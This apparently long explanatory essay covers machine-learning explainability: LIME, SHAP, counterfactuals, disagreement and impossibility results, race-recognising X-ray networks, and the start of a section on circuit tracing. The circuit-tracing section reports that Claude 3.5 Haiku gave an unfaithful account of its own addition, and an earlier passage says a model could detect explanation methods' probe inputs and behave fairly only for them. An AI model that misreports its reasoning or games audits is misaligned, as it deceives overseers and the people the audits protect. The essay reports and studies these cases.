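Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "local" because it explains one output at a time, and "model-agnostic" because it works on any model that will accept inputs and return outputs. It builds a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input, in five steps:

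1. Describe the input in parts that a person recognises, such as the words of a review or the patches of a picture.
2. Make many variants of the input by removing or replacing some of the parts at random.
3. Run the complex model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs. A linear model gives each part a fixed number of points and adds them up, and these points are the explanation.

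If f is the complex model, x the input and g a candidate surrogate from the permitted class G, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

z is a variant, and z′ is the same variant described in recognisable parts. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. L therefore measures how much the surrogate's outputs differ from the complex model's near the original. Ω(g) penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of parts that can receive points.

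Dana's case has only four possible applications, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. Suppose an application that differs from hers in one fact counts a tenth as much as her own, and the one that differs in both counts a hundredth. The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.196 and adds 0.145 for a high income and 0.145 for long employment. It correctly treats the two facts alike and comes close to Dana's real score. But it predicts 0.487 for an applicant with both advantages, which would be a refusal, while the lender's model predicts 0.9.

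If all four applications count equally, the best fit starts at 0.075 and adds 0.35 for each advantage. It gives an applicant with both advantages a score of 0.775, a correct approval, but it gives Dana 0.075 instead of 0.2. Both surrogates are correct solutions of the same formula. They differ because somebody chose a different σ, and nothing in Dana's application shows which σ is right.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, compare this problem to giving directions to a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip. On a longer one, the road that starts out north may double back, and on a very long one the driver should ignore the compass and find the motorway. They plot a wavy curve of a single variable and fit straight lines to it over ranges of different widths, all centred on the same point.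 Some lines slope up and others slope down, so the explanation of the same score can reverse when the range changes. They then use the lines to find a value of the variable that would bring the score down to −10. At the value given by one line, the true score is 91.5, and the value given by another is at a local peak of the curve.

That example was built to be difficult, and LIME has done well in easier tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models on book and DVD reviews so that each verdict depended on at most ten words. They therefore knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the right features, though only for models simple enough to need no surrogate.

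They also ran the experiment behind the well-known story of the wolves and the snow. They deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of the picture that counted towards the answer, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of them may have noticed more because they were looking at the same pictures a second time. Still, explanations that left out nearly everything about the network helped people find its main flaw.

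Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the variants and reporting the result to the user. In Dana's case, the equal-weight surrogate is off by 0.125 on each of the four scores, which is a reason to doubt that it describes the lender's rule. When there are too many variants to try them all, the explanation also depends on which ones are randomly sampled. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty, which a list of points alone does not reveal.

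### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier attempts to apply Shapley values to models and called their version SHAP. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the profit is the difference between this applicant's score and an average score. SHAP gives each feature a number for its share of that difference, which makes it a form of feature attribution.

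The calculation brings in the features one at a time and notes how much the score changes as each arrives. The change often depends on which features came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is a set of features that come before feature i in some order, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features, there are 2^19 = 524,288 possible sets S for each feature, so Lundberg and Lee also provide faster approximations.

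Most models can't run with a blank where the income should be, so an "unknown" feature needs a stand-in value. SHAP takes stand-ins from background data, such as the lender's past applicants, and averages the model's outputs. The method is easier to follow if we compare Dana with one person at a time.

An applicant who is high on both income and employment scores 0.9. If we lower income first, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a change of −0.6. If we lower it after employment, the score falls from 0.3 to 0.2, a change of −0.1. Income's share is the average of these two changes, −0.35. Employment gets −0.35 by the same reasoning, and the two shares add up to −0.7, the gap between Dana's score and this applicant's.

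Dana could easily misread these numbers. Longer employment would raise her score only from 0.2 to 0.3, but the 0.35 attributed to her short employment seems to imply a rise to 0.55, which is enough for a loan. Dividing the effect into equal shares is like giving two keyholders half the credit each for opening a safe that needs both keys. That may be a fair way to divide the credit, but neither key opens the safe even partly on its own.

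If we now compare Dana with someone who also has a low income but has long employment and scores 0.3, income gets a share of zero because it is the same for both, and employment gets the whole difference of −0.1. A lender that reported this would accurately tell Dana that employment alone accounts for the gap. But if she kept her job for some years and applied again, she would score 0.3, and the lender would refuse her again because of her low income, even though income had received a share of zero.

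A real background contains many people, and the result depends on the mixture. If half of them resemble the first comparison applicant and half the second, Dana's shares are −0.175 for income and −0.225 for employment. Employment now looks like the bigger problem only because of the other applicants, since the model treats the two facts in exactly the same way and Dana is low on both.

Lundberg and Lee defend the method with a theorem. They require three properties: the shares must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Among methods that explain an output by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression returns Shapley values with a particular set of weights,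 but breaks the first or third property with its usual ones. The theorem shows how to divide credit among features, but not whether credit should be divided at all, which is doubtful when two facts matter only in combination, as Dana's do.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, like the one the journal editor could give a rejected author, states a change that would have led to a different decision, rather than how much each factor contributed. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a customer with an income of £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She can use this without knowing how the model works, and the lender doesn't need to publish the model's inner workings. Wachter and colleagues proposed such statements as a way around the difficulty of explaining automated decisions under the EU's data-protection law. They wanted to help people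 understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that is close to the real input x and gets the desired output y′. Wachter and colleagues write this as

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term penalises an x′ that misses the target, and d measures how far x′ is from the real input. The program raises λ step by step until x′ comes close enough to the target. The suggested d is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by the feature's typical spread in the data. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few facts, which makes them easier to read.

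For Dana, the search returns the only successful application in the table, which means she would have got the loan with a high income and long employment. If this is the smallest change that works, neither improvement would have been enough alone, which she did not learn from either set of Shapley values.

Which change counts as "smallest" depends heavily on d, as an experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. Then they looked for the smallest change that would give a student an average prediction. For one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the plain squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which is far above any real scale. When they adjusted for the spread of each feature, the answer was a grade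 average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. Both answers were true of the network, but a student following the first would have worked towards unattainable grades, while one following the second would have prepared for the exam.

More seriously, the same experiment showed that the network's predictions for black students depended on race. When race could only take its two real values, every counterfactual for a black student changed the student's race to white. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, but race may still have affected their predictions, because a counterfactual includes only some of the facts on which an outcome depends. Wachter and colleagues say that looking for bias requires statistics about many decisions, and that explanations of single decisions are a poor substitute.

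A counterfactual can also be true but useless. For image networks, the nearest picture with a different label often looks identical to the original, because tiny changes to many pixels are enough to change the label. Loan applicants can face more ordinary obstacles. Wachter and colleagues mention that facts may depend on each other, as when somebody changes career to earn more. Dana might find a better-paid job but reset her length of employment to zero. The lender might also replace its model before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period, which would at least protect her from a change of model.

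### When the methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different answers about the same application. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost all the time, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one method counted a bankruptcy as a factor for refusal and another counted it as a factor against refusal.

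Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement. They applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as a feature changes slightly. The data included 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20 features, and 4,937 American defendants, described by seven. For the defendants, they trained a network to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, a program that rates how likely people are to reoffend. In ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of features ran in opposite directions overall for several defendants. The methods generally agreed less on the loan applicants, perhaps because having more features allows more ways to differ. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top words.

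On images, agreement between the methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of a picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between two of the gradient methods, which rank single pixels, was 0.001.

In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the time, they said they chose a method because it had a better theory behind it or was more recent, and about as often they said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because a model with a strange method will have a strange faithful explanation, so somebody who keeps whichever explanation sounds most sensible is selecting for rationalisations.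 The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of those who had met such conflicts in their own work either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them, which amounts to 12 of 14 people.

Disagreement between the methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Dana's income received −0.35 in one calculation and zero in another, and both values were correct because each came from comparing her with a particular other applicant. A lender's explanation is misleading if it prints "income: 0" without describing that applicant.

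Agreement between methods would not prove them right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them, which lets engineers adjust how much the methods disagree. This could help the people who read the explanations, and a model trained this way may really be simpler. But two methods can also agree because they share an assumption. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods which satisfy a standard list of axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between two such methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

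### Proofs that attribution can fail

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether you can use an attribution to work out what the model would do if a feature changed. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the background. It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the share it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

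The reason for the theorem is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and is 0.3 at £30,000 and 0.9 at the baseline of £50,000. Any complete method must then give income an attribution of −0.6, the whole difference, because income is the only feature. The lender's model might have the score rise steadily from £30,000, or fall until £32,000 and then climb steeply to the same 0.9. A pay rise of £1,000 would help an applicant earning £30,000 in the first case and hurt her in the second, but the attribution is −0.6 in both, so she can't use it to work out which model the lender has.

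Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under two assumptions. First, the feature takes continuous values around the input, and the background includes some values outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple bent lines outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. For any pattern of local behaviour and any number you like, there is then a model that behaves in that way and receives that number as its attribution. (Dana's lender has only low and high values, so her case illustrates the problem without being an instance of the theorem.)

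They state the result in the language of statistical tests. A user wants to decide from the attribution whether, say, more income would help. Sensitivity is the rate at which she correctly says yes, specificity is the rate at which she correctly says no, and both are calculated for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on each, which already reaches this limit.

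A guarantee about the least favourable model might not matter much if training never produced such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and took 20 test examples. For each feature they tested, they raised and lowered its value by as much as 10% of its range to see how the network responded, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted that response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they depend only on the network's behaviour near the example, which is what the test measured. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The version of SHAP used on the tabular data is the one that Krishna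 and colleagues' participants liked best.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding on the question first and then testing the model on it directly. Suppose you want to know whether a 5% change in any one of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input does, they calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model will detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features you vary together. But a lender's computer can score 20,000 altered applications quite quickly, and many questions Dana might ask would need far fewer.

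A more recent paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that when features rise and fall together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking leaves no pair of features undecided. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense.) A proof-checking program has verified the result, and the core of the proof takes four lines. As a rough version of the argument, suppose that income and savings rise and fall together, and that a lender trains its network twice. The two versions are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on income and the other mainly on savings. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one version and savings first for the other, a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied.

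A faithful ranking may still exist for the version that refused Dana. But the reason she gets may depend on an accident of training, and the lender could give her a different reason next month without changing its policy or its accuracy. A lender can avoid this by averaging over many trained versions, but the explanation then describes the whole group of models, and only one of them turned her down.

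### Do these methods only rationalise?

Critics also make a more basic complaint, which these results don't settle, that a surrogate model can't explain anything even when it works. It calculates in a completely different way from the network and sometimes gives a different answer, so they conclude that it produces a rationalisation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes where the stakes are high and use models that are clear from the start. For many purposes, she points out, a short decision tree or a simple weighted sum is about as accurate as a network. Dana's lender could easily do this, since its entire policy is to approve people who are high on both facts. The advice is harder to follow for tasks such as translation or image recognition, where many developers think networks are considerably more accurate.

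Babic and colleagues complain that institutions present normative reasons as if they were motivating ones, and this applies particularly well to loans. "Your income was low" is a sensible reason to refuse almost anybody a loan, so it sounds right whatever the network did. A dishonest lender could also exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial applicants. The lender could in principle build a model that recognises these applicants and treats them fairly while discriminating against real ones. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deceived these methods.

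The main reply to the complaint comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas with a model in which the molecules are points that don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet students who learn the model understand gases better than before. Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. A surrogate can be seen as an idealised model of another model. If so, it can give us some understanding of the network without calculating like it or matching it perfectly.

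Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, makes the more radical proposal that researchers should aim at understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers of science have traditionally held that a genuine explanation must be true, since otherwise the Ptolemaic theory of the planets would count as one, and Páez thinks researchers usually can't meet this condition for opaque models. Some philosophers require only the central claims behind an understanding to be true. Others drop even this requirement, including Catherine Elgin, who calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". Páez adds that what counts as success depends on the audience, because a doctor or a parole officer neither needs nor will acquire a computer scientist's understanding.

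His reasons for giving up on true explanations are weaker than his proposal. He says that a deep network's successes and failures cannot be traced to particular causal paths inside it, but researchers have since more or less done this for the modular-addition network. He also points to randomness in data selection and training. This may make it hard to say why a network has the weights it has, but a network with fixed weights ordinarily gives the same applicant the same score every time. Simplifying an explanation doesn't make it false, so there is much less need for falsehoods than he suggests.

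The comparison with physics correctly implies that a surrogate doesn't have to calculate like the network. The formulas for the modular-addition network were also an idealisation, and they still explained its answers. But physicists know when the gas model breaks down, such as at high pressure, where the size of the molecules begins to matter. A customer who receives a list of SHAP values gets no such warning. In Dana's case, the false assumption is that the effects of income and employment simply add up, and the error concerns exactly what she wants to know. The harm depends on her question, because the same assumption wouldn't mislead her if she asked only whether the lender had looked at her income at all.

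### Which questions the methods answer

LIME can faithfully show which features raise or lower the score among applications similar to this one, provided that the surrogate fits well and the lender states what it counted as similar. It is useful for catching a model that relies on snow. It is much less reliable for predicting what happens after a large change, as when Dana improves both her income and her employment.

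SHAP assigns each feature an exact share of the difference between a customer's score and the average score of some group. Few customers ask for this, but an analyst who knows the group can learn something from it. The shares are unreliable as advice about what to change, and a feature with a share of zero can still be relevant.

Counterfactual explanations suit a refused applicant best, because they describe the decision itself and are easy to check. The lender can verify that a certain change would have produced an approval by running the model once on the altered application, though it is harder to verify that no smaller change would have worked. Counterfactuals are weaker when several things are wrong at once. Dana's low income and short employment were each enough for a refusal, so changing only one would have made no difference, and a careless reader could conclude that neither was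 to blame.

None of the three methods shows how the network arrives at its score. But the explanation "we approve only people with a high income and long employment, and you have neither" is true, short and more useful than any of their outputs, and in Dana's case finding it took four runs of the model. For a real lender with hundreds of features, finding such an explanation may take many thousands of runs, and some refusals may have no explanation that short. A confusing list of attributions is not evidence that a refusal has no short explanation, since Dana's list was confusing too and her refusal had one.

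## An X-ray model that recognises patients' race

Dana's refusal had a short explanation partly because the lender's model used two facts that everybody has words for. A network that reads X-rays receives tens of thousands of pixel brightnesses, none of which means anything to a doctor on its own. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that such networks can predict very reliably from a chest X-ray whether a patient identifies as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists widely assume that this is almost impossible for a person. The 23 researchers tried but couldn't find out how the networks did it.

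The researchers used each patient's self-reported race as the correct answer and treated race as a social category rather than a biological one. This makes the result stranger, because how people identify isn't visible in the bones and organs that an X-ray shows.

The study used nine collections of images. The three largest hold about 680,000 chest X-rays of some 209,000 patients, and the others contain CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

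A network tested on new patients from the collection it had trained on reached an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 for Black patients. The AUC was still between 0.955 and 0.983 on chest X-rays from a different collection, so the networks can't have relied only on one hospital's practices. Results for other kinds of image were lower but still far above chance, such as 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

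### The explanations that failed

Gichoya and colleagues first considered the most obvious explanations. The racial groups in the data might differ in build or in the diseases they have, and the network might detect that difference. If so, a simple model given only the patient's build or diagnoses should predict race nearly as well as the network does.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
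| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the images do. The image networks also did well within each weight group (0.92 to 0.99) and on patients whose X-rays showed no disease (0.949 for Black patients). But a network trained on data with equal disease rates across the groups scored only 0.75. Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced training set may have been too small.

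Bone density was another possible explanation, since bone appears white on an X-ray and there is evidence that Black patients have denser bones on average. The researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% and trained new networks on the altered images. These networks still reached 0.960 and 0.945 on two of the collections, though the researchers concede that some bone may have remained visible.

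They also looked for a single part of the image that revealed race, such as a marker in the corner. *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports a test that divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. The published paper says that one ninth of the image is usually almost as good as the whole, which somewhat overstates the results for the lower two rows. In another test, a network did better with only the area outside the lungs (at least 0.85) than with only the lungs (at most 0.74), and best with both.

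Finally, they degraded the images. A low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, had little effect until the images were extremely blurred. Networks trained on images put through a high-pass filter, which does the opposite, kept doing well even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave results above chance.

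Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible, but allow that several features together might be. This possibility deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Suppose that each of many clues reaches an AUC of 0.60 by itself, about as good as the disease labels. If the clues are independent and their values follow bell curves of equal spread, 66 of them together reach 0.98. Removing any one clue would then barely change the model's accuracy, and the true explanation would be a list of 66 slight tendencies, which a person could read but would struggle to use.

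For the bone, filter and single-square experiments, the researchers trained new networks on the altered images. The results show which images still contain information about race, but not what the original network used, because a new network may learn to use different information.

### What a saliency map shows

The team also tried the most common way of explaining an image network, the saliency map. This is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. They used a method called Grad-CAM, which relies on the network's filters. A filter applies the same small set of weights to every part of the picture and produces a coarse grid of numbers, which are high wherever its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works in four steps:

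1. Run the image through the network and keep the grids from the last layer of filters.
2. For each filter, calculate how steeply the score for "Black" would rise if the numbers in its grid rose slightly, and average this slope over the grid.
3. Multiply each grid by its filter's average slope and add up all the grids, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

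Suppose one filter has an average slope of 2 and another has −1. A cell where their values are 0.6 and 0.1 gets 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and appears bright. A cell where their values are 0.1 and 0.5 gets 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3 and stays dark.

Five radiologists examined such maps for the race networks and saw no consistent pattern, and no part of the body stood out. When the researchers covered the highlighted region of each X-ray, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The highlighted regions may have contained something the networks used, but covering a random part of each X-ray might also have lowered the AUC.

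Even a consistent pattern in the maps would not have shown what feature the network was using, because step 3 adds the filters together and the map no longer shows which filter made a cell bright. If the maps had always highlighted the collarbone, the network could have been using its thickness, its brightness, its height in the picture or the graininess of the image around it. Cynthia Rudin, the critic of black-box models, has complained that saliency maps don't "explain anything except where the network is looking". Saliency maps can't pinpoint even a location when the clue is spread over the whole picture.

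Worse, some saliency methods produce maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Doing this erases what a network has learned, so a map that reflects it should change completely. Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed, because these methods mostly traced the edges in the picture. Grad-CAM's maps did change, so this defect can't account for their failure to explain the race networks. The change shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that a reader can learn the network's method from them.

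Later tests of explanation methods have had mixed results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a recent study in which these methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. It also cites later work by Adebayo's group, which found that explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. LIME did help students notice the snow behind the wolves, but snow is easy to see and name. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes three networks that graded Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with similar accuracy, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A doctor couldn't tell whether the networks worked differently or some of the explanations were wrong.

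### Partial explanations since 2022

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the clue to race lies in the shades of grey instead of the shapes. They used histograms, which count the pixels of each shade but don't record where they are. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that race was predictable from the histogram alone. This helps explain why the saliency maps showed no pattern, since a histogram has no locations to highlight.

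The shades of grey in an X-ray depend partly on how staff take it. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters from behind. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff often take the picture from the front with a portable machine. If one racial group has more pictures taken from the front, the view is a clue to race. Sutariya and Petersen describe such technical factors, particularly the view, as major contributors. Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation. Part of their argument was that two of their collections each came from hospitals that used the same procedures for everyone, "presumably independently of race", but that presumption now looks doubtful.

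Anatomy probably plays some part too. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used artificial images to find visible features that accompany changes in a network's output. More conspicuous bones raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black, while a larger upper lung volume and a higher collarbone lowered it. The method shows what changed in the picture as well as where, while a saliency map shows only where. A panel of experts suggested that the collarbone's height reflected the direction of the beam, but pictures taken from the front show a higher collarbone, so on their account a higher collarbone should have raised the probability. A second idea, about curvature of the spine, also predicted the wrong direction, though both ideas would have made convincing rationalisations if nobody had checked this.

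Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, attribute the networks' ability to recognise race to how the X-rays were taken rather than to anatomy. They base this on the output of an AI system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. This is weak evidence, because the system's first suggestion was right only 47% of the time on a benchmark of 57 comparisons with known answers. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* offers similar evidence from ultrasound videos of the heart, where networks predicted age and sex well but race much less well. The race predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups, and they transferred poorly to another institution. X-ray networks transfer well, so the two cases may not have the same explanation.

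None of these findings gives a percentage. The closest estimate comes from Sutariya and Petersen, who measured how much information about race networks had picked up when trained to diagnose disease. The AUC for race was 0.62 on X-rays from an outside hospital. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs reduced this to 0.59, a loss of about a quarter of its margin above chance, and barely affected diagnosis. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, cropping made no difference. These figures measure what diagnostic networks retain, so they can't be used to divide up the 0.98 of a network trained to recognise race.

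Nobody had found an explanation in 2022, but researchers now have a partial one, so far mostly about X-rays in general. They can name several things in the images that carry information about race, and view and greyness probably account for a good deal of it. Nobody can yet say which of these led the network to its answer for a single patient, or in what proportion.

### Whether a diagnostic network uses race

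A network that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments did not test this. Sutariya and Petersen are more careful, citing work by Ben Glocker and colleagues that found about as much information about race in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs. If training on X-rays had taught the diagnostic networks to rely on race, we would expect them to contain more of this information than the other network. Earlier studies found that diagnostic networks miss disease more often in Black patients, but these gaps tend to disappear after researchers adjust for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

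The worry remains serious because doctors would struggle to notice this kind of error. If a network did worse for Black patients because of a clue that radiologists can't see, they wouldn't find the fault by examining the X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check performance separately by race, sex and age. Another approach is to make the clue less useful. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training on randomly altered copies of the images makes networks worse at detecting race and also fairer.

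*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 299 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. The AUC for disease did not differ significantly between racial groups in any of the models. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other, and in one group of 156 models the median gap was about nine percentage points. Both findings can be true because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If every score in one group is slightly higher, the ranking within that group stays the same, but more of its healthy members cross the threshold for a diagnosis.

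### Do doctors need the explanation?

Many ethicists think that doctors can use an unexplained model if it has proved accurate. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers and found 27 against a general requirement to explain and 17 in favour. A common argument against the requirement, which Alex London introduced in 2019, is that it sets a double standard. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing why they work, as they did with paracetamol, so they should accept a network on the same terms. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors are justified in relying on a sufficiently reliable system.

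Supporters of explanation reply that evidence about a network's accuracy is more likely to be confounded than evidence about a drug. The race signal strengthens their case. A diagnostic network might do well in testing because sicker patients more often have X-rays taken from the front, and then do badly at a hospital that takes X-rays differently. The 299 models raise a second problem, because a regulator who asked only for the AUC would have passed them all as equally good for every group. Both problems are reasons for more thorough validation, though, and validation rather than explanation exposed the false alarms.

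An accurate model also does no good if people ignore its output. Hildt describes a network that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen, recognising cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers and missing fewer of them. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those without them. Hildt thinks the lack of any explanation may have contributed, but nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts, and the network's many false alarms are an equally plausible reason.

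Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations without claiming that they reproduce a network's method. Their best evidence is a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of a network. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the network's output. They were more likely to follow the network when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A map that shows only where to look can help someone who knows what a lesion looks like, because she can judge the spot for herself.

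Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found the opposite. Explanations have sometimes made people more likely to follow a machine uncritically, or made the human and the machine together perform worse. Explanations with no content have produced about as much trust as genuine ones. As remedies, they suggest making doctors record their own judgement before they see the network's, or wait thirty seconds to see it. They also point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, and that we rely on them anyway.

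This defence works much better for lesions than for race. A radiologist can check a highlighted lesion but not a faint excess of grey across the whole picture, and a map that highlights the lungs would probably reassure her even if the network was also using that excess. To detect errors of this kind, the hospital has to count false alarms and missed diagnoses in each group of patients, which it can do without knowing how the network works.

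## A language model's account of its own addition

Users can ask a chatbot how it did a sum, which isn't possible with an X-ray network that recognises a patient's race. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company had released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model hadn't used it. The researchers traced the calculation and found that one part of the model had estimated the size of the sum while another had worked out its last digit.

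The answer therefore has two explanations that a person can follow. The model's own explanation is a rationalisation. The researchers' explanation seems faithful for the part of the computation it covers, so the answer isn't a-rational, but finding that explanation took much more work than asking the model.

### How circuit tracing works

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next. Its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layers between them process the information at each token. Single units in these processing layers are hard to interpret because the same unit often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because the model represents more concepts than it has units.

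Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by building a stand-in, which they call a replacement model. It imitates the processing layers with a much larger number of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active at an average token. Leaving out some details, training looks for the stand-in with the lowest value of

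Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

Here y is the output of a layer in the original model, ŷ is the stand-in's imitation of it, and the sum runs over all the layers. The first term penalises poor imitation, and λ sets how heavily the second term penalises activity. A feature that is usually inactive tends to stand for something fairly specific, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Researchers work out what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

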